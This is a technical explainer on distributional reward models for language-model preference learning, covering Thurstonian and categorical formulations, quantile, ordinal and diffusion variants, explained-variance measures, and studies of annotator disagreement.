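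$$\sigma_i \approx \frac{0.985}{V_i} - 1.$$

For "Englishman" $V_i$ was 0.426, which gives a dispersion of about 1.31.

Case V, which assumes equal dispersions, reproduced the 78 vote shares with an average error of 3.6 percentage points, and Case III, which allows unequal ones, reduced the error to 2.5. The comparison was biased towards Case III, which had twelve more numbers to adjust and was not tested on new data. Thurstone also admitted that the probable errors of the individual dispersions were "undoubtedly large". The item "Jews" had the widest dispersion, which Thurstone took as a sign that the pupils' attitudes varied more towards Jews than towards any other group. This matches the DPL interpretation of a wide spread as disagreement among people, but the case is awkward for that interpretation because Thurstone had warned five years earlier that a group split by prejudice might not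 follow a normal curve. Burros and Gibson (1954), in *A Solution for Case III of the Law of Comparative Judgment*, dropped the requirement that the dispersions be roughly equal but kept the normal curves.

Reward-model datasets are much sparser than Thurstone's full table. Each item in HH-RLHF pairs two candidate replies to one conversation, so a reply is usually compared only once. A reward model can estimate the spread of that reply's utility only because the same network scores every reply. If comparisons involving replies about financial aid often go against the model's predictions, training adjusts the shared weights, and the predicted spread rises for all replies with similar features, including ones nobody has compared. The model therefore learns how reliably people agree about a kind of reply, and it will miss disagreement that depends on a detail the network doesn't detect.

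### Two outputs on a language model

Siththaranjan and colleagues started from Llama-2-7B, an open language model from Meta with 7 billion parameters. They gave it a linear output layer with two outputs, $f_1$ and $f_2$, and set

$$\mu_a = f_1(a), \qquad \sigma_a = \log\big(1 + e^{f_2(a)}\big).$$

The second function, softplus, turns any number into a positive one. It converts a model output of 0 to a standard deviation of 0.69, an output of 5 to about 5.01, and an output of −5 to about 0.007. The curve flattens as the output falls, so the standard deviation shrinks ever more slowly and never reaches zero.

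They fine-tuned the network with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Each training step used two comparisons, and the learning rate started at $3 \times 10^{-6}$ and fell to a tenth of that. They trained for one pass over the combined helpfulness and harmlessness data, or two passes over either half alone, which kept the number of steps about the same. The single-score model used for comparison had the same network and settings but only one output.

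The extra output adds only about 4,100 weights to the existing 7 billion, a negligible increase. It also didn't reduce accuracy. After training on the combined data, the mean-and-variance model matched the helpfulness labels on 68.4% of test pairs, compared with 68.2% for the single-score model.

Fang and colleagues use a slightly different version of the model, applying softplus to get the variance rather than the standard deviation. When several people have judged a pair, they also train on the share $q$ who preferred $a$, with the loss $-q\log\Phi(z) - (1-q)\log(1-\Phi(z))$. Reducing those votes to a majority label would discard the upsets from which the model learns the spread.

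### Split votes without majority cycles

Separate spreads let the model fit voting patterns that no set of BTL scores can. Suppose $a$ has mean 1.5 and standard deviation 2, while $b$ and $c$ have means 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.5. Then $a$ beats $b$ 60% of the time, $b$ beats $c$ 92% of the time, and $a$ beats $c$ 77% of the time. Under BTL the score gaps add up, so the first two figures would imply that $a$ beats $c$ about 94% of the time.

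With this flexibility, the model ranks $a$ first in the three-response example where a single-score model ranked $b$ above $a$. Means of 6, 0.9 and 0 with standard deviations of 20, 0.5 and 0.5 give vote shares of 60%, 62% and 90%, compared with true shares of 60%, 60% and 90%. The fit improves further as the standard deviation of $a$ increases, but it would be perfect only if that standard deviation were infinite. The true standard deviations are 4.9 for $a$ and 0.6 for $b$, so the model correctly identifies $a$ as the divisive response but greatly overestimates how divisive it is.

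The mean-and-variance model cannot represent a majority cycle, which hidden context can produce. For example, a third of annotators might rank three responses $a$, $b$, $c$, another third $b$, $c$, $a$, and the last third $c$, $a$, $b$. Each person's ranking is consistent, but two-thirds of annotators prefer $a$ to $b$, two-thirds prefer $b$ to $c$, and two-thirds prefer $c$ to $a$. In the model, $\Phi(z)$ exceeds one half exactly when $\mu_a > \mu_b$, so matching all three majorities would require $\mu_a > \mu_b > \mu_c > \mu_a$, which is impossible. Whatever the spreads, at least one of the three predictions must be 50% or lower where the true value is 67%. Adding a correlation between the draws wouldn't help, because it changes the denominator of $z$ but not the sign.

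The formula also limits how lopsided the votes can be. For three responses,

$$z_{ac} = \frac{s_{ab}\,z_{ab} + s_{bc}\,z_{bc}}{s_{ac}},$$

and $s_{ac}$ never exceeds $s_{ab} + s_{bc}$. So if $a$ beats $b$ and $b$ beats $c$, then $a$ must beat $c$ by at least the smaller of those two majorities. Economists call this moderate transitivity. He and Natenzon (2024), in *Moderate Utility*, studied a broad class of models in which the chance of a choice depends on a utility difference divided by a distance, as it does here. They proved that for the class as a whole a form of moderate transitivity is the only directly testable restriction. BTL is stricter and requires at least the larger majority.

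Thurstone's framework doesn't impose such order by itself. Morrison's *Testable Conditions for Triads of Paired Comparison Choices* relaxes the assumptions of Case V to get 42 models, and most of them can violate stochastic transitivity, the family of conditions to which these rules belong. DPL is orderly because it uses normal curves. A normal curve is symmetric, so its mean is also its median, and the response with the higher mean must win the majority.

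The same symmetry makes the model rank the Pell Grant reply too low. The reply loses four votes in five, so a model that fits those votes must give it a lower mean than its alternative, although its expected utility is 1.2 units higher. The learned mean estimates expected utility only if the real distribution of utilities is close to symmetric. That distribution is skewed for a reply that matters enormously to a few people, and the useful output for such a reply is the spread.

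### The same outputs as a warning about unreliable scores

Several reward models have the same two outputs but treat a wide spread as a reason to distrust the score. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, also predict a mean and a standard deviation for each reply. They train on ratings of separate qualities such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity, and not on comparisons. For a rating $R$ the loss is, up to a constant,

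$$\log \sigma + \frac{(R - \mu)^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

which is lowest when $\sigma^2$ equals the average squared distance of the ratings from the mean. If half the raters give a reply 0 and half give it 4, the best fit is a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. No rivals come into it.

Lou and colleagues also trained the model a second way, drawing a score from the predicted distribution and penalising its squared distance from the rating. On average that penalty is $(\mu - R)^2 + \sigma^2$, so it pushes every spread towards zero, however much the raters disagree. This version scored higher on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models (92.9 against 91.7 with one base model, 89.9 against 87.6 with another). But they used the version trained on the likelihood, which models the distributions better, for their work on uncertainty.

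They describe the variance as aleatoric and measure epistemic uncertainty separately, by how much three such models disagree. But their results don't separate the two cleanly, because each model's variance also rose sharply on arithmetic problems, which they used as a stand-in for unfamiliar material. The loss doesn't require a network to output a sensible variance for text unlike its training data, so a large variance there may reflect epistemic uncertainty rather than disagreement among annotators.

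Sun and colleagues want a single measure of uncertainty to cover both disagreement among people and replies unlike anything in the training data. They argue that a large standard deviation doesn't make a reply's score uncertain if its mean is far from those of other replies, so they measure the average overlap between its distribution and theirs. When they reversed a growing share of the training labels, the overlap rose until half were reversed and then fell, as it should if it tracks inconsistent votes. It was also higher on mathematics, legal questions and Chinese and Japanese text than on ordinary chat. The measure is useful for deciding when to ignore a score, but a developer can't use it to tell which of the two causes made the score uncertain.

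*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) separates the two by attributing the noise to the annotator. The method uses background information to predict a factor for each person, which multiplies the difference between two rewards. A factor near zero makes that person's votes close to coin flips, and a negative one means the person tends to pick the worse answer. The method then computes a confidence interval for each reward, which narrows as data accumulate. However, it assumes that everyone shares the same underlying rewards, so it cannot represent disagreement among careful annotators about a particular reply.

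The difference in purpose matters most when a developer acts on the spread. In one experiment, Lou and colleagues ranked candidate training pairs by uncertainty and kept only the more certain half. Applied to the admissions assistant, this filter would tend to remove replies about the Pell Grant, the very replies DPL's designers would want a developer to read.

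## The categorical model and freer distributions

A normal curve has a single peak, so when some people love a response and others reject it, the mean-and-variance model fits a wide curve around a middling utility that perhaps nobody holds. In the categorical model, Siththaranjan and colleagues replace the curve with $n$ evenly spaced utility values, $u_1 < u_2 < \dots < u_n$, and train the network to assign each value a probability for each response. They used ten values, from 0 to 1 in steps of one ninth.

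### A sum over two grids

The network has one output per grid value, $f_1(a), \dots, f_n(a)$. A softmax turns these outputs into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_i(a) = \frac{e^{f_i(a)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{f_j(a)}}.$$

To predict a vote, the model draws one value independently for each response. The higher value wins, and a tie counts as half a win for each side:

$$P(a \succ b) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} p_i(a)\,p_j(b)\,w_{ij}, \qquad w_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } i > j\\ \tfrac12 & \text{if } i = j\\ 0 & \text{if } i < j.\end{cases}$$

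The loss for a comparison that $a$ won is $-\log P(a \succ b)$, as before.

Take a grid of three values, 0, ½ and 1. Response $a$ divides people and has 40% of its probability at 0, 60% at 1 and practically none between. Response $b$ has 80% at ½ and 10% at each end. Multiplying the probabilities gives every possible pair of draws:

| | $b$ at 0 (10%) | $b$ at ½ (80%) | $b$ at 1 (10%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
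| $a$ at 0 (40%) | 4%, tie | 32%, $b$ wins | 4%, $b$ wins |
| $a$ at 1 (60%) | 6%, $a$ wins | 48%, $a$ wins | 6%, tie |

Response $a$ wins 54% of the time and ties 10% of the time, so the model predicts that 59% of annotators will pick it. The loss is 0.53 if an annotator picks $a$ and 0.89 if the annotator picks $b$.

Each vote then shifts probability along the grid. Let $G_b(u)$ be the chance that a fixed utility $u$ beats $b$, which in this example is 5% for 0, 50% for ½ and 95% for 1. When $a$ wins, the slope of the loss is

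$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial f_i(a)} = -\,p_i(a)\,\frac{G_b(u_i) - P(a \succ b)}{P(a \succ b)},$$

so training raises the outputs for grid values that beat $b$ more often than $a$ does on average, and lowers the rest. A win for $a$ therefore adds weight at 1, and a defeat adds weight at 0. If annotators keep disagreeing about $a$, both ends keep their weight.

Whether the result has two peaks depends on how often $a$ beats other responses. Suppose one response's utility is almost certainly 0.3 and another's is almost certainly 0.7. If $a$ beats each of them half the time, almost none of its probability can lie between those values, so the model must put half below 0.3 and half above 0.7. The 2023 paper's simulation shows this pattern, with a coin flip making some responses worth either a lot or nothing.

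The categorical model's freer distributions did not make it more accurate on real data. After training on the combined helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, it agreed with the helpfulness labels on 66.2% of test pairs, two percentage points below both the single-score and the mean-and-variance models.

### The entropy bonus

Siththaranjan and colleagues added a term to the categorical loss because they found that it stabilised training. It rewards each response's distribution for having high entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the grid:

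$$-\kappa\,\mathbb{E}_a\Big[-\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(a)\log p_i(a)\Big], \qquad \kappa = 0.1.$$

One likely reason the bonus helps is that the slope above contains the factor $p_i(a)$. Once a grid value has lost nearly all its probability, further votes hardly change that probability, and the bonus keeps every value's probability from falling that low.

The entropy bonus also makes the learned distributions wider than the votes require. Entropy is 0 when all the probability is on one value and $\log 10 \approx 2.30$ when it is spread evenly over ten, so an even distribution lowers the loss by 0.23. By comparison, a model that predicts every vote at 50% has a loss of 0.69. Suppose two replies are interchangeable and annotators choose between them at random. Two distributions concentrated on the same value would fit these votes perfectly, and so would two even ones. The even ones have higher entropy,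 so the bonus favors them, and both replies end up with a standard deviation of 0.32 out of a possible 0.5.

If everyone prefers $a$ to $b$, the likelihood is perfect whenever all of $a$'s probability lies above all of $b$'s. The bonus then favours spreading $a$ over roughly the top five values and $b$ over the bottom five, which gives each a standard deviation of about 0.16 even though no one disagrees. Comparisons with more responses would constrain both distributions further. If a response has two sharp peaks at the ends of the grid, the bonus instead lowers the standard deviation by filling in the gap between them. A developer should therefore compare a categorical model's spreads with one another and be wary of treating any single spread as a measure of disagreement.

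### Two peaks and majority cycles

The categorical model's grid lets it exactly reproduce the true win rates in the three-response example, where a single-score model ranked $b$ first although $a$ had twice the expected utility of $b$. Those rates are 60% for $a$ over $b$, 60% for $a$ over $c$ and 90% for $b$ over $c$. The categorical model can match them by giving $a$ a utility of 0 with probability 40% and 1 with probability 60%, $b$ a utility of 1/9 with probability 10% and 3/9 with probability 90%, and $c$ a utility of 2/9 with certainty. Then $a$ beats both $b$ and $c$ whenever its utility is 1, and $b$ beats $c$ whenever the utility of $b$ is 3/9.

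No three normal distributions can do this. The win rates correspond to $z$ values of 0.253, 0.253 and 1.282. As before, let $s_{ab}$ be the standard deviation of $u_a - u_b$. The gaps in means add up, so

$$0.253\,s_{ac} = 0.253\,s_{ab} + 1.282\,s_{bc}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad s_{ac} \approx s_{ab} + 5.06\,s_{bc}.$$

But the triangle inequality, which also underlies moderate transitivity, requires $s_{ac} \le s_{ab} + s_{bc}$. Both statements can hold only if $s_{bc} = 0$, but then the utilities of $b$ and $c$ would differ by a fixed amount, and the votes between them could not split 90 to 10. The proof does not assume independence, so it also rules out correlated normals.

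Normal distributions can only approach these win rates by making $a$ ever wider, whereas the categorical model fits them with a moderate spread. But the categorical model does not determine how far apart the peaks are. If $a$'s upper value were 4/9 instead of 1, every win rate would stay the same, but $a$'s mean would fall to 0.27, below $b$'s 0.31.

The grid can also represent a majority cycle, which the mean-and-variance model rules out. Number nine grid values from 1 to 9 and let three responses each have equal probability on three of them:

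- $a$ on 2, 4 and 9
- $b$ on 1, 6 and 8
- $c$ on 3, 5 and 7

There are nine equally likely pairs of draws for $a$ and $b$, and $a$ wins five of them, because its 2 and 4 each beat only the 1 and its 9 beats all three of $b$'s values. Likewise, $b$ beats $c$ in five of nine pairs, and $c$ beats $a$ in five of nine. Each set averages 5, so ranking by the mean gives a three-way tie.

Because the model draws utilities independently, it can represent only mild cycles. Three independent distributions can at best form a cycle in which each beats the next about 62% of the time. The earlier example, in which a third of annotators hold each of three rotated rankings, produces majorities of 67%, so the model still cannot represent it. Those majorities depend on how one person's utilities for different responses are related, which neither form of DPL represents.

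### Quantiles of ratings

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Crowd Feedback via Distributional Preference Reward Modeling*, also used a categorical distribution to describe a crowd's preferences. Their loss came from optimal transport, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Later that year Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, replaced the categorical model's fixed utility values with learned ones. Dorka's quantile reward model fixes the probabilities instead of learning them, and estimates, for example, the score below which 10% of a reply's distribution lies.

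This needs absolute ratings. For each quality that annotators scored, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, Dorka trained a set of linear layers on the output of a frozen language model, one layer for each quantile $\tau$. If $q$ is the predicted value and $y$ the rating, the loss is $\tau(y-q)$ when the prediction is too low and $(1-\tau)(q-y)$ when it is too high. For the 10% quantile an overestimate costs nine times as much as an equal underestimate, and the total is lowest when a tenth of the ratings fall below the prediction. A second network then looks at the prompt, gives each quality a weight $g_m$, and combines the quantiles:

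$$Q(\tau) = \sum_m g_m\,Q_m(\tau).$$

Dorka used pairwise comparisons only to train the weights, applying the ordinary BTL loss to the mean of the combined distribution and keeping the quantile layers fixed.

On RewardBench, the model scored 91.2, against 83.6 for a BTL model of the same size (8 billion parameters). Most of that gap probably comes from training on ratings, because ArmoRM, which also learns from ratings but predicts one number per quality, scored 90.8.

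Dorka presents the method as a way to keep conflicting preferences as separate peaks, but the combining step can merge them. If every rater gives a reply 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, and the two qualities have equal weight, then all the helpfulness quantiles are 1 and all the harmlessness quantiles are 0. Every combined quantile is therefore ½, and the output has no spread. A true mixture would have half its probability at 0 and half at 1. The quantile model can show that people disagree about how helpful a reply is, but it averages away a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, which is the kind of hidden context that the 2023 paper was meant to find in HH-RLHF.

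### Ratings read off a language model

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (February 2026) introduced the Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model, which returns to pairwise comparisons and a fixed grid. A language model receives a prompt containing some criteria, a reply, and an instruction to score the reply from 1 to 9. The method takes the model's next-word probabilities for the nine digits, rescales them to add up to 1, and treats them as the reply's distribution, so it needs no new output layer. Its developers trained Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on 130,000 comparisons.

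The training objective is almost the categorical DPL loss, but it counts only strict wins and gives no credit for ties. If annotators split evenly between two replies that everybody finds equally good, DPL can put both on the same value and fit the split exactly. The ordinal loss would be infinite, because neither reply ever strictly beats the other. To fit an even split without ties, at least one of the distributions has to straddle the other. Some of the spread in an ordinal model may therefore result from avoiding ties.

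The paper also proves that moving the winner's probability up a step or the loser's down a step never worsens the objective, so training pushes winners towards 9 and losers towards 1. The same holds for DPL's categorical loss, but there the entropy bonus counteracts the push. An optional second stage anchors the scale by using a label for each reply: good (7–9), normal (4–6) or bad (1–3). In its simplest form, this stage rewards only draws that fall inside the labelled ranges. When a good reply is compared with a bad one, the good reply wins in every such draw, so a 9 is rewarded no more than a 7. The developers therefore enlarged the rewarded region until a higher score for the winner increased the reward again, and called the method Region Flooding Tuning.

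The 32-billion-parameter model averaged 74.2 over four benchmarks, ahead of GPT-4o's 71.3, the best earlier result in the comparison. Training the same model with the BTL loss instead lowered scores by 1.1 to 2.1%, which is the paper's clearest evidence that learning a distribution helps with ranking. Using the most probable digit as the score, instead of the mean, reduced performance by 8.7 to 17.5%, mostly because of ties.

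Adding the quality labels, which GPT-4o produced with some manual correction, left the 32-billion-parameter model's average almost unchanged at 73.9. Better labels helped more. Labels from six experts on a role-playing dataset, mixed with ordinary comparisons, raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 68.1 to 70.2.

The labels also made the model's confidence more trustworthy. The developers grouped the nine scores into the three quality levels and compared the model's confidence with how often it was right. The average discrepancy was 26.7 percentage points for the untrained language model, 10.6 after training on comparisons, and 5.2 with the quality labels. This comparison covers only the quality level of a reply. The paper does not test whether the width of a distribution matches the variety of opinion among people.

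Its definition of disagreement is also narrower than hidden context. It covers annotators who agree on which reply is better but differ about the margin, as when one labels a pair good and normal and another labels it good and bad. When the quality labels contradict the recorded preference, the developers treat the pair as an error and remove it, though this affected fewer than 0.1% of pairs. Under this definition, a low-income student who prefers the Pell Grant reply and a high-income student who doesn't would not count as disagreeing. *Z-Reward* (2026), which scores generated images, also learns a distribution over rating levels, and states more explicitly that the distribution is the model's own prediction and not a record of what annotators thought.

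A language model can also produce a distribution by answering several times. In *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a model writes several critiques of each reply, each ending in a score. The method then compares every score for one reply with every score for the other, which is a sampled version of the double sum over two grids.

### Diffusion reward models

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, object to all of these designs that they fix the form of the distribution in advance. A normal curve has one peak, a categorical model is only as fine as its grid, and separately learned quantiles can come out in the wrong order. Their September 2026 model borrows the technique behind many image generators. During training, they take a known reward $r_0$, mix it with random noise $\epsilon$,

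$$r_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\; r_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon,$$

and train a small network to predict the noise from $r_t$, the noise level $t$ and a frozen language model's representation of the prompt and reply. To score a reply, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in ten steps, which leaves one possible reward. Doing this 32 times gives 32 rewards, and their histogram is the estimated distribution. The added network has 12 million weights, compared with 7.5 billion in the language model, and scoring takes about 1.6 times as long as with a single-score model.

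One version learns from 569,000 rated examples that cover up to 19 qualities. The other learns from 273,000 comparisons, which is harder because a comparison contains no $r_0$ to add noise to. Wang and colleagues therefore set $r_0$ to ½ for every winner and −½ for every loser, and add a BTL loss on the denoised rewards.

With these invented targets, a second peak need not mean that people disagree. A reply of a kind that wins 70% of its comparisons has a target of ½ seven times in ten and −½ otherwise. A network that reproduced those targets would output two peaks, with a mean equal to the Borda count minus one half. It would do so both for a divisive reply and for a mediocre one that everybody ranks above some rivals and below others. The BTL term doesn't fix this. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it is only a stand-in for the likelihood of the votes under the whole distribution. It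 averages the loss over different rewards, whereas DPL takes the loss of the averaged win probability. Because the BTL loss is a convex function of the reward difference, extra spread in that difference always increases the average loss, so an upset cannot widen the distributions here as it can in DPL.

The two versions averaged 66.2 and 65.8 across six scores from five benchmarks, compared with 62.3 for ArmoRM, 64.1 for Dorka's quantile model and 66.1 for the mean-and-variance model of Lou and colleagues. The lead over ArmoRM and the quantile model is smaller than it looks. One benchmark, RMB, has two parts in which a model judges pairs and two in which it picks the best of several replies. The RMB figures for ArmoRM and GPT-4o match the average of all four parts as *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports them, but the diffusion model's 78.0 covers only the pairs.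 Averaging its own four results gives about 70.4, which would lower its overall average from 66.2 to about 65.0. The single-score model whose frozen representations the diffusion model uses averaged 64.3, and the best single-score model in the comparison, also with 8 billion parameters, averaged 76.9.

The scores also depend heavily on how the samples are drawn. Wang and colleagues use guidance, a technique from image generation that exaggerates the text's influence on each denoising step. A guidance scale of 1 adds no exaggeration and comes closest to sampling from the network's learned distribution. At that setting the ratings version scored 57.6 on RewardBench v2, compared with 65.6 at the chosen scale of 7. Raising the number of steps from 10 to 100, which should follow the denoising process more faithfully, cut the score to 49.4. The samples that rank replies best therefore follow the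 learned distribution less closely, which makes it harder to interpret their histogram as a picture of human opinion.

Wang and colleagues did check that histogram against people, using HelpSteer2, a dataset in which several annotators rated each reply from 0 to 4. Disagreement is common there. For helpfulness, 43% of replies received ratings at least two points apart, and 24% received both low and high ones. The researchers compared the ratings version's samples with the actual ratings, and did the same for three baselines: the overall distribution of ratings used for every reply, one normal curve used for every reply, and a single score per reply. Lower distances are better:

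| | Wasserstein | Jensen–Shannon | $L_1$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Helpfulness** | | | |
| Diffusion model | 0.804 | 0.215 | 0.907 |
| Overall distribution for every reply | 1.030 | 0.231 | 1.012 |
| One normal curve for every reply | 1.032 | 0.254 | 1.054 |
| Single score | 1.032 | 0.254 | 1.407 |
| **Correctness** | | | |
| Diffusion model | 0.846 | 0.251 | 1.006 |
| Overall distribution for every reply | 1.019 | 0.224 | 0.994 |
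| One normal curve for every reply | 1.024 | 0.252 | 1.052 |
| Single score | 0.995 | 0.415 | 1.386 |

The Wasserstein distance is the average number of rating points that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The other two measures compare the probabilities at each rating without accounting for how far apart the ratings are. The diffusion model is best on all three for helpfulness. For correctness, it has the lowest Wasserstein distance, but the overall distribution of ratings, which does not depend on the reply, is slightly better on the other two. The model seems to learn roughly where a reply's ratings lie better than it learns the exact probability of each rating.

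The model's outputs have several peaks more often when people disagree. For helpfulness, the share of multi-peaked outputs was 37.6% where ratings differed by at most one point, 55.5% where they differed by two or more, and 63.2% where a reply received both low and high ratings. For correctness, the shares were 37.6%, 54.7% and 62.0%. Even so, multiple peaks are only a weak sign of disagreement about an individual reply. At these rates, about 53% of the replies with multi-peaked outputs for helpfulness would have ratings two or more points apart, compared with 43% of all replies. Wang and colleagues tested only the version trained on ratings, not the one trained on comparisons, which are the only kind of data DPL uses.

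## What the spread shows about missing variables

DPL can reveal hidden context only if its distributions widen when a relevant variable is missing from the input. Siththaranjan and colleagues treat a wide distribution for a single response as evidence that missing variables change how good that response is. For a whole dataset, they summarize all the distributions with one number, the explained variance, or $r^2$.

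### Explained variance

In ordinary regression, $r^2$ is the share of variation in an outcome that the recorded variables account for. The DPL version takes the mean $\mu(a)$ and the variance $\sigma^2(a)$ of each response's learned distribution and computes

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)] + \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2(a)]},$$

with $a$ drawn uniformly from the set of responses. The variance of the means measures how much responses differ from one another. The average of $\sigma^2(a)$ measures how much the utility of one response varies with the hidden context. If nobody's circumstances or tastes made any difference, $r^2$ would be 1, and $1 - r^2$ is the share of the variation that the model attributes to hidden context.

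Take five replies from the admissions assistant with mean utilities of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The variance of those means is 2.

| Spread of the five replies | Variance of means | Average variance | $r^2$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard deviation 0.5 for all | 2 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| 3 for the Pell Grant reply, 0.5 for the rest | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 1.41 for all | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 1.41 for all, means twice as far apart | 8 | 2 | 0.80 |

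One reply that divides people sharply gives the same $r^2$ as mild disagreement about every reply, and readers can tell the two cases apart only by looking at the spreads of the individual replies. The last row has the same disagreement as the row above it, but its $r^2$ is higher because the replies differ more in quality. A developer could therefore raise $r^2$ by adding obviously bad replies to the dataset, without anyone changing their mind. The unit of utility doesn't affect $r^2$, since doubling every utility multiplies both terms by four. However, comparisons may still fail to determine $r^2$ uniquely.

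### A test with a known answer

The 2023 simulation tests DPL's estimated spread in a case where the true spread is known. A hidden coin flip makes each response whose number $a$ is at least 0.8 worth either $2a$ or nothing and does not affect the others, so the true standard deviation is $a$ for the affected responses and zero for the rest. DPL, which had no information about the coin, gave wide distributions only to the responses the coin affected.

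The true $r^2$ in this setting is easy to work out. Every response has an expected utility equal to its number, so the variance of the means is $1/12 \approx 0.083$. The average hidden variance is

$$\int_{0.8}^{1} a^2\,da \approx 0.163,$$

which gives an $r^2$ of about 0.34. The coin matters for only a fifth of the responses but accounts for two-thirds of the variation in utility. Someone who saw only the 0.34 might conclude that people disagree about nearly everything.

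The simulation breaks one of DPL's assumptions. The model draws the utilities of the two responses in a comparison independently, but in the simulation a single coin flip applies to both. When responses at 1.0 and 0.9 are compared, either both are worth double or both are worth nothing and tie, so 1.0 wins 75% of the time (counting ties as half). With independent flips, it would win 62.5% of the time. DPL still found the affected range, probably because four-fifths of the responses each one is compared with lie below 0.8, where sharing a flip makes no difference. The test was otherwise easy because the responses varied along one dimension, the affected range had a sharp edge, and every simulated choice below that edge was free of error.

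### Helpful and harmless labels

Siththaranjan and colleagues ran a language test on HH-RLHF, which has separate helpfulness and harmlessness parts. Training on the labels as Anthropic released them did not hide the objective very well, because most prompts in the helpfulness part are innocent questions or requests, while people wrote most of the prompts in the harmlessness part to provoke bad behaviour. A reward model could therefore predict from the prompt whether the annotator had judged helpfulness or harmlessness. The trained models scored replies to innocent prompts by helpfulness and replies to hostile prompts by harmlessness.

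The researchers therefore chose half of the comparisons at random and had GPT-3.5 relabel them by the opposite objective, with instructions based on those that Anthropic had given its annotators. For harmlessness, they asked which reply was more harmful and recorded the other as the winner. After that, the prompt no longer gave the objective away. They then trained DPL models on the helpful labels, the harmless labels and the two combined:

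| $r^2$ by training labels | Helpful only | Harmless only | Both together |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mean-and-variance model | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Categorical model | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both models gave a lower $r^2$ when the training data mixed the objectives, as they should. How far it ought to fall depends on how much the objectives conflict. Suppose that helpfulness and harmlessness scores have the same average and the same variance $V$ across replies, with a correlation of $c$ between them. If each objective supplies half the labels, a reply's mean utility is the average of its two scores, and

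$$\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)] = \frac{V(1+c)}{2}, \qquad \text{added hidden variance} = \frac{V(1-c)}{2}.$$

The total stays the same, so mixing multiplies $r^2$ by $(1+c)/2$. This leaves $r^2$ unchanged if the objectives always agree, and halves it if they are unrelated. If they are exactly opposed, every reply has the same average and $r^2$ is 0. On these rough assumptions, a correlation of about 0.3 would produce the fall from an average of 0.83 to 0.53, and a correlation of about 0.4 would produce the categorical model's fall from 0.58 to 0.41. A mild positive correlation is plausible because the instructions for spotting harm listed "inappropriate and unhelpful" replies among the examples.

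The experiment works as a positive control. The researchers introduced a strong hidden variable, and both forms of DPL detected it. The experiment provides less evidence about HH-RLHF as released, where much of the same variable was visible in the prompt.

How to interpret any single value of $r^2$ also remains open. With only one objective in the data, the mean-and-variance model left 11% of the variation unexplained for helpfulness and 23% for harmlessness. Some of that must come from annotators' differences and mistakes. The relabelling probably added more, because each single-objective set mixed human labels with GPT-3.5's. When GPT-3.5 judged by the same objective as the original annotators, it agreed with them 63% of the time, about as often as Anthropic's own researchers had. If two labellers make independent mistakes about a shared right answer, 63% agreement means each is right only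 about three-quarters of the time.

What counts as a low $r^2$ also differs between the two models. The mean-and-variance model had an $r^2$ of 0.53 for mixed objectives, and the categorical model had the same value for harmlessness alone. The entropy bonus, which widens the categorical distributions, may explain part of the difference. An $r^2$ is therefore useful mainly when compared with another from the same kind of model. Siththaranjan and colleagues could make that comparison because they knew which variable was missing and could split the data by it. A developer who doesn't know the missing variable would have only the $r^2$ for the combined data.

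### Disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied naturally occurring disagreement between annotators. They obtained the individual judgements behind two existing datasets whose public versions contained only aggregated labels. In MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs of replies, four annotators judged each pair, either calling a tie or marking a slight or significant preference for one reply. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators scored each reply from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a one-point gap between two replies as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one.

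Annotators diverged on a pair if they preferred different replies, excluding pairs with only ties and slight preferences. This happened on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators significantly preferred one reply while others significantly preferred the other.

These rates depend on how disagreement is defined, what annotators were asked, and how the data was cleaned. Wang and colleagues, who built the diffusion reward model, counted every MultiPref pair with votes on opposite sides, however slight, and got 46%. But when the question was which reply was less harmful, annotators were fully consistent on 87% of examples. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out examples with high disagreement, which removed much of the evidence of hidden context that a DPL model trained on it could have used.

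To find out why people's preferences diverged, Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes. Three of the researchers independently labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset, and their agreement was moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
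|---|---:|---:|
| Length of the reply | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One reply complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both replies refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors and made-up facts | 14% | 24% |

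The columns add up to about 160% because many pairs had more than one cause. The samples were small, so a figure like 20% could easily be several points off. The zeros for refusals in HelpSteer2 are probably due to a difference in prompts, since MultiPref took some of its prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data.

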